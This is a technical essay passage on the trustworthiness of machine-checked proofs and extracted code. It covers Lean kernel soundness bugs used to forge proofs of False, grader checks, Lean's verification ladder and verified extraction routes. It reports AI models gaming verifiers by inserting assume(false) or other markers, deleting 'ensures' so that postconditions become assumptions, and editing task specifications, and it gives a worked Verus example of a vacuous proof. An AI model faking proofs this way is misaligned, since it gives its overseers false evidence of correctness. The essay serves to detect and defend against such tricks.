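*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from an account of the incident by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later. The release notes *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) have the same date and acknowledge that the bug worked even against comparator.

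In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a notice to a security mailing list, Brossard (2026) describes building a proof that 0 = 1 that passed the usual checks. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms, and a tool that replays stored proofs through the kernel accepted it. Brossard compares the danger to a compromised software supply chain, since a project could import a library containing a forged proof and build on it without noticing. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* now lists the bug as a medium-severity security vulnerability.

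### When one proof fools two checkers

The obvious protection is to run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. Lean has several, and the main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the bug with nested types, but the Collatz disproof still passed a week-old copy of it.

That copy of nanoda had an unrelated bug and failed to verify the type name in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and a fix came out about a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Usually a proof that exploits a bug in one checker contains a step that the other rejects. Here the official kernel never checked the hidden expression, so the author could put anything there, including an expression that only the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim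 Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

A second proof checker protects less against a deliberate search for a forged proof than against honest mistakes, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an honest mistake in a proof has a one in a million chance of slipping past each checker, independently. It then slips past both once in a trillion times, so the second checker makes this a million times less likely. Someone searching for a forged proof can discard every failed attempt and needs only one success, so the rate per attempt hardly matters. The outcome depends on whether each checker has a bug that the search can find, and whether one proof can exploit both. If each checker has such a bug with a probability of one half, independently, the second checker lowers the chance of a successful forgery from one half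 to one quarter at best.

Independent checkers are also hard to find, so someone who runs four may get only two independent checks. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, with machine-checked proofs that parts of it are correct. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the same bug with nested types. Another checker, sonanoda, is a modified copy of nanoda (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "sonanoda"*).

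After the Collatz case, de Moura predicted, "This is going to keep happening." The release notes *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), dated 10 August, list three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of the three could fool comparator when it ran only the official kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to search for proofs of False, and reported three more ways to get one. The release notes *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), dated 21 August, list the fixes.

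| Fixed in | Flaw | What a forger needed | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | The kernel did not check one kind of definition for undefined variables | A metaprogram in the kernel's own process | Comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2 | The kernel skipped an argument in nested types | A declaration sent directly to the kernel | The current nanoda rejected the proof, but a week-old copy accepted it |
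| 4.33.1 | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | A specially built input | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 4.33.1 | The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition | A specially built input | nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably lacks the flaw |
| 4.33.1 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | A specially built input and at least 18 GB of free memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

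The flaw in judging propositions is the most worrying for people who rely on two checkers, because a forger could use the same bug against both. The overflow was an implementation error rather than a mistake in logic. A kernel is a compiled program with a runtime, so the fourth of the five conditions applies to the checker as well as to the server. The same release stopped using old versions of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, because bugs in them could in rare cases make Lean produce wrong results.

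Besides issuing patches, Lean's developers made the kernel type-check the induction rules that it generates, which it used to install unchecked, according to the September release notes *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). The developers also turn known exploits into public tests for all checkers. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject the exploit behind the Collatz disproof, whereas version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* does the same for the misjudged propositions. Such tests prevent old bugs from returning but can't show that no new ones exist.

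Each of the five flaws in the table needed an input built to exploit it, and none is known to have let an honest mistake through. For proofs by people who want them to be right, p₂, the chance that the second condition fails, is still very low. It is harder to be confident of this for a model trained or prompted to get a proof accepted by any means, because a flawed checker can accept a proof of False just as it accepts a real proof. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and after July that looks like the right default.

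### Axioms and assumption markers

Someone faking a proof usually doesn't need a kernel bug, because every practical tool lets authors assert a claim without proving it. Lean has `sorry`, Rocq has `Admitted`, Dafny and F\* have `assume`, and Verus has `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`. Later sections cover `assume!` in the Rust tool hax and an agent that silenced proof obligations in SPARK.

Here is the round trip for the decoder, written in the style of Verus:

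```
proof fn round_trip(m: Seq<u8>)
    requires m.len() < 0x1_0000_0000
    ensures decode(encode(m)) == Some(m)
{
    assume(false);
}
```

The specification is fine, but the proof is vacuous. The marker assume(false) adds "false" to the facts that Z3 may use. Verus then uses Z3 to check whether the facts can all be true while the postcondition fails. They can't, because "false" is never true, so Verus reports success no matter what encode and decode do.

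Real cases can be less blatant. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The function returns "false" at the first number that is too large, and "true" if the loop finishes. Proving this function correct requires a loop invariant, here a statement that all the numbers inspected so far are below the threshold. The model instead put an assume just before the last line, stating the fact that the invariant would have established. The code is correct, but the verifier's approval is no evidence of that, because the verifier would also have approved a loop that skipped half the list.

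Markers also have legitimate uses, so a project can't simply ban them. For example, Verus cannot check the code inside an operating system call, so a developer describes what the call does in a postcondition and marks the function `external_body`. Verus accepts the description without checking any code. These descriptions are part of the TCB, and a reviewer has to read each one.

Lean records assumptions as axioms and can list the ones a proof depends on. Ordinary Lean proofs use up to three standard axioms, which mathematicians accept as harmless. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The axiom of choice picks an element from any type that isn't empty. The third applies when an author groups the elements of a type by some relation to form a quotient, and it makes related elements equal in that quotient. A proof with a gap also depends on the axiom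 sorryAx, and any axiom the author invented appears under its own name. In the first section's example, a reader who asked for the list would have seen the false axiom about read4.

Native evaluation adds axioms of another kind. The kernel computes slowly, so Lean lets an author run compiled code instead and have the kernel accept the result without checking it. The proof then depends on the compiler and on any hand-written code that runs in place of a definition. Irving (2025) posted a case on Lean's forum in October in which the kernel and the compiled code disagreed about a 64-bit constant. The kernel evaluated it to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code to 1, which immediately gave a proof of False. A developer had a fix within five hours. Since version 4.29, Lean lists a separate axiom for each computation that a proof accepts this way. External checkers can't confirm these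 steps because they don't have Lean's compiler. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a mismatch in Lean's string-slicing function that is also not a kernel bug.

### How graders catch faked proofs

Researchers who score AI-written proofs have to check for these tricks, or their results mean little. Di and colleagues needed a filter to catch them when generating 6.9 million verified Rust programs as training data. The most common trick was to edit the specification. In one example, a model deleted the keyword "ensures", which moved the postconditions into the list of preconditions, so the verifier took as given everything it was meant to check. Adding assumption markers was also common. Smaller models were more prone to cheat, and Di and colleagues warn that training without a filter makes a model cheat increasingly often.

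The best available numbers come from Strelbytska and colleagues, who gave eleven models the 150 small Rust tasks of VerusBench, an older benchmark, with three samples per task and up to ten attempts per sample. For every task that a model never solved, they classified the last attempt of each sample. Of these 1,065 attempts, 5 percent had passed the verifier, but the grader rejected them because the model had changed the task's code or specification. That is about 1 percent of all 4,950 samples. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the count leaves out such edits on tasks that the model solved in another sample.

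Edits of this kind made up 27 percent of GPT-5.6-terra's failures and 24 percent of Grok-4.5's, though Grok-4.5 had only 21 failures. The two strongest models, Opus-5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, had none, but they had only 15 failures between them. The rate was 0 to 1 percent on two sets of much longer tasks, where the models could barely rewrite the problem because they returned only the body of the proof, which the grader inserted into the original file. Neither group of researchers gives a separate rate for added markers. Still, these figures suggest that such tricks are uncommon among current models but far too frequent to skip the check.

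The check itself can be an ordinary program with no AI in it. Strelbytska and colleagues use two tests:

1. Is the task unchanged? The program parses the original file and the submission, removes the proof annotations, and compares what is left: function signatures, preconditions, postconditions, definitions and executable code. The submission may add lemmas but may not delete or alter anything in the task.
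2. Are there new markers? The program collects every assumption marker in the submission and rejects any that the task did not already contain. Markers that the task's author put there stay legal.

The second test needs more than a text search for "assume", because a model can import admit under another name or put assume(false) inside a macro, and the test has to recognise both. Lean's axiom list is more robust in this respect because Lean follows the dependencies of the finished proof, regardless of how they are written in the source text.

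Some tricks involve neither an edit nor a marker. Di and colleagues found that Verus had accepted a program with an endless loop just before its last line. The program never finishes, so any claim about the result of a finished run is trivially true. Verus now requires a reason why each loop must stop.

A proof can also pass both tests legitimately and still establish nothing about a working system. Strelbytska and colleagues describe a protocol in which a group of computers elects a leader. The property to prove was that two computers never lead in the same term. The AI prover first claimed to have a counterexample, but a second AI agent found that it broke the protocol's rules. The prover then found a valid proof. But as the protocol was written, no computer in a group of two or more could ever become a candidate, so the property held only because no leader could be elected. This is a fault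 in the specification, and no check on the proof would have revealed it.

### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's manual arranges its checks in order of strength, and each is meant for a less trustworthy author than the one before.

| Check | What it rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick marks in the editor | An unfinished proof or a sorry in this theorem; honest bugs in tactics | A sorry or an invented axiom in another theorem that this one uses |
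| Listing the axioms | Gaps and invented axioms anywhere in the proof's dependencies | A metaprogram that adds a theorem without sending it through the kernel |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel; bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's state | Corrupted proof files, attacks on the user's machine, altered notation, kernel bugs |
| Comparator with an external checker | Deliberately malicious proofs; bugs that only one of the checkers has | The five remaining risks below |

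For ordinary work by colleagues, the tick marks and the axiom list are usually enough. The manual recommends running lean4checker routinely in automated builds and reserves comparator for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and unaligned AI.

Before comparator existed, Rute (2025) had proposed on Lean's forum that Lean support a tool of this kind officially, since the two available ones might rely on buggy components. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the user writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem with sorry in place of its proof. The untrusted author supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then does the following:

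1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the author's metaprograms can do to the machine.
2. It exports the finished proof to a text format, and from then on works only with the export.
3. It checks that the theorem and every definition that the theorem uses are identical in both files. An author therefore can't keep the wording of a theorem and quietly change what a word in it means.
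4. It compares the proof's axioms with a list that the user has approved.
5. It replays everything through the official kernel, and through nanoda if the user has switched that on.

The external checker is optional, and the sample configuration in the instructions leaves it off. With the official kernel alone, comparator would have accepted the Collatz disproof, so a statement that a proof "passed comparator" is incomplete without the names and versions of the checkers used. The result can also be trusted only if the user did not build the solution beforehand, because the solution's metaprograms could have altered the challenge file.

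According to the manual, a user of comparator still depends on five things: the soundness of Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox, the absence of a bug that affects all the checkers at once, and a challenge file that states the right theorem. The fourth condition should be stricter: no single proof should be able to fool all the checkers, even through a different bug in each. In the Collatz case, one proof got past both checkers although no single bug affected both. Users can reduce this risk by using checkers with separate origins, keeping them up to date, and rechecking old proofs after every soundness fix. Brossard recommends rechecking for anyone whose security depends on Lean.

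The challenge file matters even more when an agent writes the code as well as the proof. Comparator allows a challenge to leave a definition open for the author to fill in. In an example from the instructions, a challenge meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true leaves the definition of "answer" open and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds if and only if "answer" does. An author can define "answer" as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial, and Comparator accepts it. The instructions therefore require a further reviewer, possibly a person, for every challenge with an open definition.

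A request to write `encode` and `decode` and prove the round trip also leaves both definitions up to the AI, so the do-nothing functions from the previous section would pass every check on the ladder.

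## Extraction: how a proved definition becomes a program

After a proof checker accepts the theorem about the decoder, the developers still need a program fast enough for a server. A proof assistant can evaluate decode, but slowly. As Dima explains in *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq’s extraction pipeline* (2025), its interpreter may have to work through proofs as well as data. Extraction deletes the proofs and types and passes what remains to an ordinary compiler. The third of the five conditions is that the program still means the same afterwards.

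### One definition, step by step

The decoder has no proofs inside it, so a different function makes a better example. The function lookup returns the number at position i in a list l, counting from zero. Its third argument, h, is a proof that i is less than the length of the list. In Rocq, slightly simplified:

```
Fixpoint lookup (l : list nat) (i : nat) : i < length l -> nat :=
  match l, i return i < length l -> nat with
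  | [],     _   => fun h => match not_below_zero h with end
  | x :: t, 0   => fun h => x
  | x :: t, S j => fun h => lookup t j (drop_one h)
  end.
```

If the list is empty, h is contradictory, because no position is below zero. The lemma not_below_zero derives False from h, and a match on a proof of False needs no branches. If i is 0, the function returns the first element, x. Otherwise i is j + 1, and the lemma drop_one turns the proof that j + 1 is in range for the whole list into a proof that j is in range for the rest of it, t. This style is attractive because lookup never has to return an error.

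Erasure replaces every type and every proof with a dummy value written □ ("box"). The result belongs to λ□, a small untyped language of functions, data and case distinctions. Here λh means "a function that takes h":

```
lookup l i =
  match l with
  | []     => λh. (no branches)
  | x :: t => match i with
              | 0   => λh. x
              | S j => λh. (lookup t j) □
```

Extraction removes both lemmas. It keeps the parameter h, although h only ever receives □. Erasure can't always drop such parameters, because code that runs only after receiving a proof might then run immediately, including code in branches that the proof was there to rule out.

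Erasure deletes types and proofs, but it can leave other data that the program doesn't need. Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025) show this in *MetaRocq* with a function that reverses a list whose type includes its length. Before erasure, the function needs a cast, justified by a proof that n + (m + 1) equals (n + 1) + m. The cast is a match on that proof. A match on an equality proof has only one branch, so erasure can replace the match with that branch, which removes the cast. But n and m are numbers, so the erased program still passes them around.

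From λ□, Rocq's verified extraction goes to Malfunction, an untyped language very close to the one that the OCaml compiler uses internally, and OCaml's own back end produces the machine code. Rocq's older extraction plugin prints OCaml source instead. For lookup it prints roughly this:

```
let rec lookup l i =
  match l with
  | [] -> assert false  (* absurd case *)
  | x :: t -> (match i with
               | O -> x
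               | S j -> lookup t j)
```

### The lost precondition

The OCaml function takes a list and a number, so any OCaml code can call it with position 5 of a three-element list. The call runs off the end of the list, reaches the "absurd" case and raises an exception. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) confirms that extracted programs can reach such cases, and points out that a crash is better than output that contradicts a theorem. The crash does not make any theorem about lookup false, because the original definition requires a proof that the position is in range, which unverified OCaml code does not have to supply, and nobody could prove that 5 is less than 3.

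Other functions don't crash but can return wrong answers. If the developers write a binary search that takes a proof that its input is sorted, an unverified caller can pass it an unsorted list after erasure, and the search may report that a number in the list is absent. The decoder has a similar weakness because its condition |m| < 2³² appears only in the theorem and not in the code for encode.

For lookup the remedy is cheap. The developers write a second function inside the verified core:

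checked(l, i) = some (lookup l i h) if i < length(l), and none otherwise

In Rocq, the comparison can supply the proof `h` in the branch where it succeeds. If OCaml code can call only `checked`, the theorem covers every list and position that a caller might pass. For binary search, a similar runtime check would remove the speed advantage, because checking that a list is sorted means reading all of it. Whoever writes the caller must then ensure that the list is sorted, and in an unverified shell only review and testing can check this.

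### Where Rocq and OCaml disagree

Deleting proofs is not always harmless, because Rocq and OCaml also differ slightly in what programs mean. A Rocq function can return a boolean for the input 0 and a number for every other input, with a type that describes exactly this. OCaml has no such type, so the older plugin inserts Obj.magic, an unsafe cast that makes OCaml's type checker accept anything.

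The order of evaluation also matters. In Rocq or Lean, a function that chooses between two arguments gives the same answer whether or not the unused one is evaluated. But a strict language evaluates all arguments before a call, and the unused one may contain a recursive call that never finishes. Lean marks such functions so that its compiler copies their bodies into the caller. Dima's erasure tool for Lean had to do the same.

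The most serious mismatch concerns purity. In a seminar talk on the research, Arends (2025), in *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq*, reproduces a small program that crashes because of it:

- id_or_zero b returns a function if b is true, and the number 0 if b is false.
- apply_or_false b x calls x if b is true, and ignores x if b is false.
- assumes_pure f = apply_or_false (f tt) (id_or_zero (f tt)), where tt is a dummy argument.

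In Rocq, f tt has one value, so both calls return the same result and the program calls x only when x is a function. An OCaml caller can pass an f that returns false the first time and true after that. In practice, OCaml evaluates the right-hand argument first, so id_or_zero returns 0. The second call to f returns true, and the program tries to call the number 0 as a function. The operating system then terminates it with a segmentation fault. OCaml's type checker can't prevent this, because f has exactly the type the function requires.

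### What a correctness theorem covers

For a long time, this step had only paper proofs. Letouzey's 2004 thesis is the basis of the older plugin, and *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) dates the first machine-checked proof about erasure to 2019. In *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024) then built a complete route from Rocq to Malfunction and verified it in Rocq.

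Write C(t) for the Malfunction program that the pipeline produces from a Rocq expression t, and V(v) for the way Malfunction represents a value v. The heap h is the memory that holds a program's changeable data. The main theorem then has this form:

⊢ t : I, t ⇝* v, v irreducible → for every heap h, (C(t), h) ⇓ (V(v), h)

In words: if t has type I and Rocq can compute it down to v and no further, then running the compiled program gives the compiled form of v and leaves the heap as it was. The hypotheses are these:

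- I is a first-order data type. Its values contain data only, with no functions inside, as with booleans or a list of numbers.
- t is closed and free of axioms, so it doesn't depend on anything without a definition.
- The surrounding definitions are well formed, and every constructor has all its arguments. An early pass rewrites the program into this shape.
- No data type in the program takes a parameter, at least in the version that Arends reproduces. A list type made specially for numbers satisfies this, but the generic list type doesn't.

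Only the final result has to be first-order. The announcement *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19* states that the definitions used to compute it may have any type Rocq allows.

The argument for a number t goes as follows, in the account by Tabareau and colleagues.

1. Computation on t must end, at some irreducible n. (This property is called strong normalisation.)
2. Computation preserves types, and an irreducible closed number is an actual numeral such as 7, so n is a numeral.
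3. Evaluating arguments first, as OCaml does, also leads from t to n.
4. The erased version of t therefore evaluates to the erased version of n, which is n itself, because a numeral contains nothing to erase.

Tabareau and colleagues assume the first step as an axiom. Proving it inside Rocq would imply that Rocq's logic is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving that within the logic. They also assume that Rocq's check on recursive definitions has certain properties. These assumptions are about Rocq's theory, not the extraction code. Anyone who relies on a Rocq proof already hopes the theory is sound, although normalisation is a somewhat stronger assumption.

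The rest of the proof follows the structure of the compiler. Each pass T has a precondition, a postcondition, and a proof that if a program p evaluates to v, then T(p) evaluates to some v′ that corresponds to v. The developers join two passes by proving that the postcondition of one implies the precondition of the next.

### Linking with unverified code

A theorem about complete programs is not enough for a server, whose shell calls the core with data that arrives at run time. Forster and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about functions. For a function t from numbers to numbers and a number u, it amounts to

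t u ⇝* n → C(t) applied to C(u) gives n

More generally, unverified OCaml code can safely call an extracted function if the function's arguments and result are first-order and the caller passes values of the right type. `decode` qualifies because it takes bytes and returns either bytes or "none", and `checked` qualifies too. The original `lookup` doesn't, because one of its arguments is a proof, which isn't first-order data.

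There is no such theorem for functions that take other functions as arguments, and assumes_pure is a counterexample to the obvious one. People can prove only the weaker result that such an extracted function behaves correctly if every function passed to it behaves like some Rocq function. Nobody can check that condition automatically for arbitrary OCaml code. A practical rule for the shell is therefore to pass data rather than callbacks across the verification boundary. For example, a core that needs to produce log messages can return a list of them instead of taking a logging function.

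### What "verified extraction" leaves out

The first gap is quotation, the initial step in which unverified code turns a Rocq definition into a data structure describing it, which the verified pipeline then compiles. If quotation got the definition wrong, the pipeline would correctly compile a different program from the one defined. Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues (2026) found in *Misquoted No More* that work on verifying quotation for Rocq had made little progress in three years.

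On the output side, the theorem reaches only as far as a formal model of Malfunction. Users must still trust the Malfunction compiler, OCaml's back end and the runtime, and trust that the model matches how these tools behave.

The interface file is a less obvious risk. Malfunction has no types, so OCaml checks callers against a separate file that lists the types of the extracted functions. The program that generates this file is unverified, according to MetaRocq's project documentation, *Verified Extraction from Rocq to OCaml* (2022). According to the 2025 version, the generator also ignores any reordering of a type's constructors, except for booleans. Users request such reorderings to match existing OCaml types. If a user swaps the constructors Allow and Deny but the interface file keeps the old order, the caller's Allow reaches the core as Deny. The proof of the reordering pass doesn't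 cover the interface file.

Several options fall outside the theorem too:

- Inlining, which copies a function's body to the places that call it.
- Unboxing, which stores a value without its wrapper when the type has only one constructor with one meaningful argument.
- Simplifying function calls at compile time.
- The translation of infinite data, such as endless streams.

MetaRocq groups these under a flag named "unsafe", so an auditor should ask for the exact extraction command as well as the name of the plugin. The auditor should also check for axioms. If the extracted code still uses one, the plugin turns it into a call to an external function, which somebody has to write by hand, as the next section discusses.

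Finally, the plugin is itself a Rocq program, so its developers first extracted it with the old plugin, then used the result to extract it again. A fault in the old plugin could in principle have survived this process, but only by introducing an error into the new plugin that the new plugin reproduced when extracting itself. The other gaps deserve more of an auditor's time.

### How the other routes compare

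Every route in this table also depends on the hardware and on the proof checker or, for F\*, on F\* itself and Z3.

| Route | Output | What has a machine-checked proof | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Rocq plugin | OCaml, Haskell or Scheme | None of the plugin's code | The plugin, the target language's compiler and runtime |
| Verified Rocq extraction | Malfunction | Erasure and translation | Quotation, the interface file, the Malfunction and OCaml compilers, the runtime |
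| Œuf | Assembly | The compiler, plus a check on each quotation | The model of assembly, the assembler and linker |
| CertiCoq | C, WebAssembly | Much of the compiler | Quotation, the unproved parts, and whatever compiles the output |
| CakeML, from the proof assistant HOL | Machine code | The compiler, plus a proof for each translated program | The model of the processor, code linked in from outside |
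| F\* through KaRaMeL | C | None of the extraction | F\*'s extraction, KaRaMeL, the C compiler |
| Lean's own compiler | C | None of the compiler | The Lean compiler, the C compiler, Lean's runtime |

Most projects still use the older plugin. Filliâtre and Letouzey describe it in *Program extraction*, a chapter of Rocq's manual. Forster and colleagues point out that its code has changed since the last published account of its theory.

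Œuf and CakeML close the quotation gap through translation validation, which checks each translation instead of proving the translator correct. Œuf compiles a simply typed subset of Rocq's language. An unverified program produces a description of a definition, a Rocq function turns the description back into a definition, and Rocq checks that the result equals the original. If quotation went wrong, the check fails and the user gets no program. CakeML is a subset of Standard ML, a relative of OCaml, with a verified compiler for six processor architectures. An unverified tool translates a HOL function into a CakeML program and generates a proof that the two correspond, which HOL then checks. Of the established routes, these two come closest to an unbroken chain of proofs.

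CertiCoq accepts more of Rocq's language than Œuf but relies on unverified quotation. Korkut, Stark and Appel describe how its users can compile the resulting C with CompCert, a verified C compiler, and add a verified garbage collector. Verifying *CertiCoq-Wasm*, a back end for WebAssembly, also exposed a corner case in the implementation of Rocq's primitive integers that led to unsoundness and that ordinary use had not revealed.

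A compiler proof can also start from a wrong model of the source language. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2026) presents a verified compiler from Dafny to CakeML, and existing proofs cover the steps from CakeML to machine code. Andrici and colleagues object that no formal link connects the mathematical model of Dafny in such work to the Dafny tool that programmers use. A user who verifies a program with the ordinary tool still has to trust that the tool agrees with the model.

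The F\* route is the most widely deployed of the verified-code routes that end in C. Cryptographic code from EverCrypt, a library verified in F\*, runs in Firefox, the Linux kernel and the network software WireGuard. KaRaMeL, which translates suitable F\* programs to C, has no machine-checked proof. Years of use by large projects are evidence that it works, but any mature compiler has the same kind of evidence.

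### Secure extraction against hostile callers

The theorems so far assume that unverified code respects the interface. Andrici and colleagues proved a stronger result for a part of F\*, using a framework called SEIO\*. Their example is a verified wrapper around an untrusted AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent work on it, rereads it, and reports success only if a validation function accepts the new contents. They proved in F\* that whenever the wrapper reports success, the contents it last read are a valid result for the task. SEIO\* preserves this property when the extracted wrapper is linked with an unverified agent.

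Extraction takes two steps. In the first, called quotation, an unverified program builds a typing derivation, a tree that records how the F\* program is built from its parts. F\*'s type checker then confirms that the derivation describes exactly the original program, so a mistake in quotation makes extraction fail. In the second step, a function verified in F\* translates the derivation into a program in λio, a small language with file operations.

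Write P for the verified program, P↓ for its extracted form, and C[P] for P linked with surrounding code C. A trace t is the sequence of file operations, with the final result. The theorem is

∀ C_T. ∃ C_S. ∀ P, t. C_T[P↓] can produce t ⟺ C_S[P] can produce t

C_T is any well-typed code in λio, and C_S is code in F\*. So for every attacker at the lower level there is an F\* attacker that causes exactly the same behaviour. If a λio agent could make the extracted wrapper report success on invalid contents, some F\* agent could do the same to the original wrapper, which would contradict the proof in F\*.

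This avoids the assumes_pure problem because λio's types, unlike OCaml's, separate functions that may perform file operations from functions that may not, so an attacker can't pass an impure function where the program expects a pure one.

The result is narrow, though some of its limits are temporary. The language has no recursion, and all its programs terminate. It also lacks refinement types, which F\* programs normally use to state preconditions. The attacker must be well typed in λio, so the theorem doesn't cover a C library that writes to arbitrary memory. The code passes through an unverified step from λio to λ□, then through Malfunction and OCaml before it reaches a processor. The model records what each read returned but doesn't represent the disk, so the theorem would still hold if another process changed the file after the second read.

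Two earlier F\* frameworks, SCIO\* and SecRef\*, turn some of the lost preconditions into run-time checks. They rely on F\*'s unverified extraction, and Andrici and colleagues haven't yet connected them to SEIO\*. Connecting them would give roughly what the lookup example needs, an automatically generated version of `checked` with a proof that it still protects the core after extraction.

### Lean in late 2026

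Much of the recent AI-written verified software is in Lean, whose optimising compiler has no correctness proof. The compiler removes proofs early, rearranges the program, adds instructions that count references to each piece of memory, and prints C. Dima also notes that Lean's kernel and compiler receive different versions of a recursive function. The kernel receives a version in which Lean has replaced the recursion with special operators called recursors, while the compiler receives the function as the programmer wrote it. The term that the kernel checked is therefore not the one that runs, and anyone who reads a Lean theorem as a statement about running code relies on the code that produces both versions to keep them equivalent.

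As an alternative, Dima wrote an erasure tool from Lean to λ□ and sent its output through Rocq's verified pipeline. On a small set of benchmarks, the resulting programs ran about 2.5 times slower than those from Lean's compiler. Much of the slowdown came from arrays. Lean counts references, so a program can overwrite an array in place when nothing else refers to it. Doing this safely under OCaml's memory management takes extra work. The tool didn't support input and output or fixed-width integers, and it has no correctness proof.

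This work became part of a larger project to share verification effort. *Peregrine* (2026) presents a common route through λ□ from the proof assistants Rocq, Lean and Agda to languages including OCaml, C, Rust, WebAssembly and CakeML. The middle of the route is verified in Rocq, but the project claims proofs for only some of the front ends and back ends. It hopes to verify all of them in the long term.

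Some teams avoid Lean's compiler. SampCert, a library that adds calibrated random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and runs in an Amazon product. Its developers wrote their own extractor, and Lean (2026) lists that extractor in the trusted base in place of the compiler. A small translator for one library is easier to review than a general compiler, but it has far fewer users to find its bugs.

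*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), announced in November, is a port of the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean, written by AI agents under one expert's direction. It compiles C, not Lean, so the team has to compile it with Lean's ordinary compiler before running it. They list the Lean compiler, a C compiler and Lean's runtime as trusted, in place of Rocq's extraction and OCaml.

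Their tests nevertheless give useful evidence about extraction. They ran the original and the port on the same inputs and compared an intermediate form of the compiled program. The results were identical for all 18,807 programs at one optimisation level and all 18,808 at another. The original had gone through Rocq's extraction and OCaml, and the port through Lean's compiler and C. A translation fault on either side that affected these results would have shown up, unless both sides had the same fault. The tests don't cover inputs outside the sample, but few unverified compilers have been compared this directly on a program of this size.

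### Should the proof reach machine code?

Carrying the proof down to machine code inside one logic ensures that each theorem fits the next and leaves no trusted translator between the proved definition and the instructions. This lowers both p₃ and p₄, defined in the first section as the chances that extraction and compilation go wrong. Users still have to trust a processor model, and such models can be wrong, as in the xv6 project.

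Speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. In benchmarks that Arends reproduces, verified extraction took about 0.8 to 1.35 times as long as the older plugin on four substantial programs, and CertiCoq's programs took about 1.0 to 2.6 times as long. On a fifth program, the older plugin produced no result. The slowdown was larger for Lean, whose compiler has optimisations designed for Lean programs.

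Gaps in coverage are harder to fix. *Crane Lowers Rocq Safely into C++* (Weaver and Korkut, 2026) describes a new extractor being built at Bloomberg because no existing one met the company's requirements for readable C++ that follows its coding practices. A team in that position will often choose an unverified translator over a verified one if only the unverified one produces code that its programmers can read and link with existing code.

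Maintenance has probably been the strongest argument against full verification. MetaRocq, the project behind verified extraction, has about 250,000 lines, including 45,000 for erasure and 20,000 for the translation to OCaml. Every change to Rocq's language can break some of them. The project has kept up so far. Rocq (2026) lists a version 1.0.0 from March for Rocq 9.1, though no other package in its index depends on it.

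This argument is getting weaker as proofs take less work. Wang and colleagues moved about 149,000 lines of Rocq to Lean in roughly six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote around 75 of the more than 900 definitions in SEIO\*, mostly proofs of lemmas that people had stated. A team with such tools could plausibly verify Lean's erasure step, and perhaps keep the proof up to date as the compiler changes. That would be worth doing even without the rest, because every program Lean compiles depends on erasure.

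For a single server in which an unverified OCaml loop feeds bytes to the decoder, replacing OCaml's compiler with a verified one would not fix errors in how the loop handles partial reads. The developers would do better to start with verified extraction, leave the unsafe options off, pass only first-order data between the verified core and the OCaml code around it, and check preconditions inside the core. A proof down to machine code is most useful where the verified part is nearly the whole program, as in a cryptographic routine or a small operating system kernel.

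## Hand-written code that replaces a verified definition

Even when an extractor is verified, developers often tell it to use their own code instead of translating a definition, usually because the translated code would run too slowly.

Rocq's basic type of natural numbers, nat, has two constructors, O for zero and S for "one more than", so 3 is S (S (S O)). This suits proofs by induction but makes programs very slow. A program that stores the length of a one-megabyte message this way needs a chain of a million S's, and it has to walk along one of the chains to add two lengths. Rocq's binary integers are much faster, but people replace those too. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes a verified program that checks the answers of SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. Replacing Rocq's binary integers with OCaml's machine integers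 made the checker 7 to 10 times faster.

### Replacements in Rocq and Lean

In Rocq, the command `Extract Constant` replaces a function or a constant with OCaml code, and `Extract Inductive` replaces a data type:

```
Extract Inductive nat => int [ "0" "succ" ]
  "(fun zero next n -> if n = 0 then zero () else next (n - 1))".
Extract Constant plus => "(+)".
```

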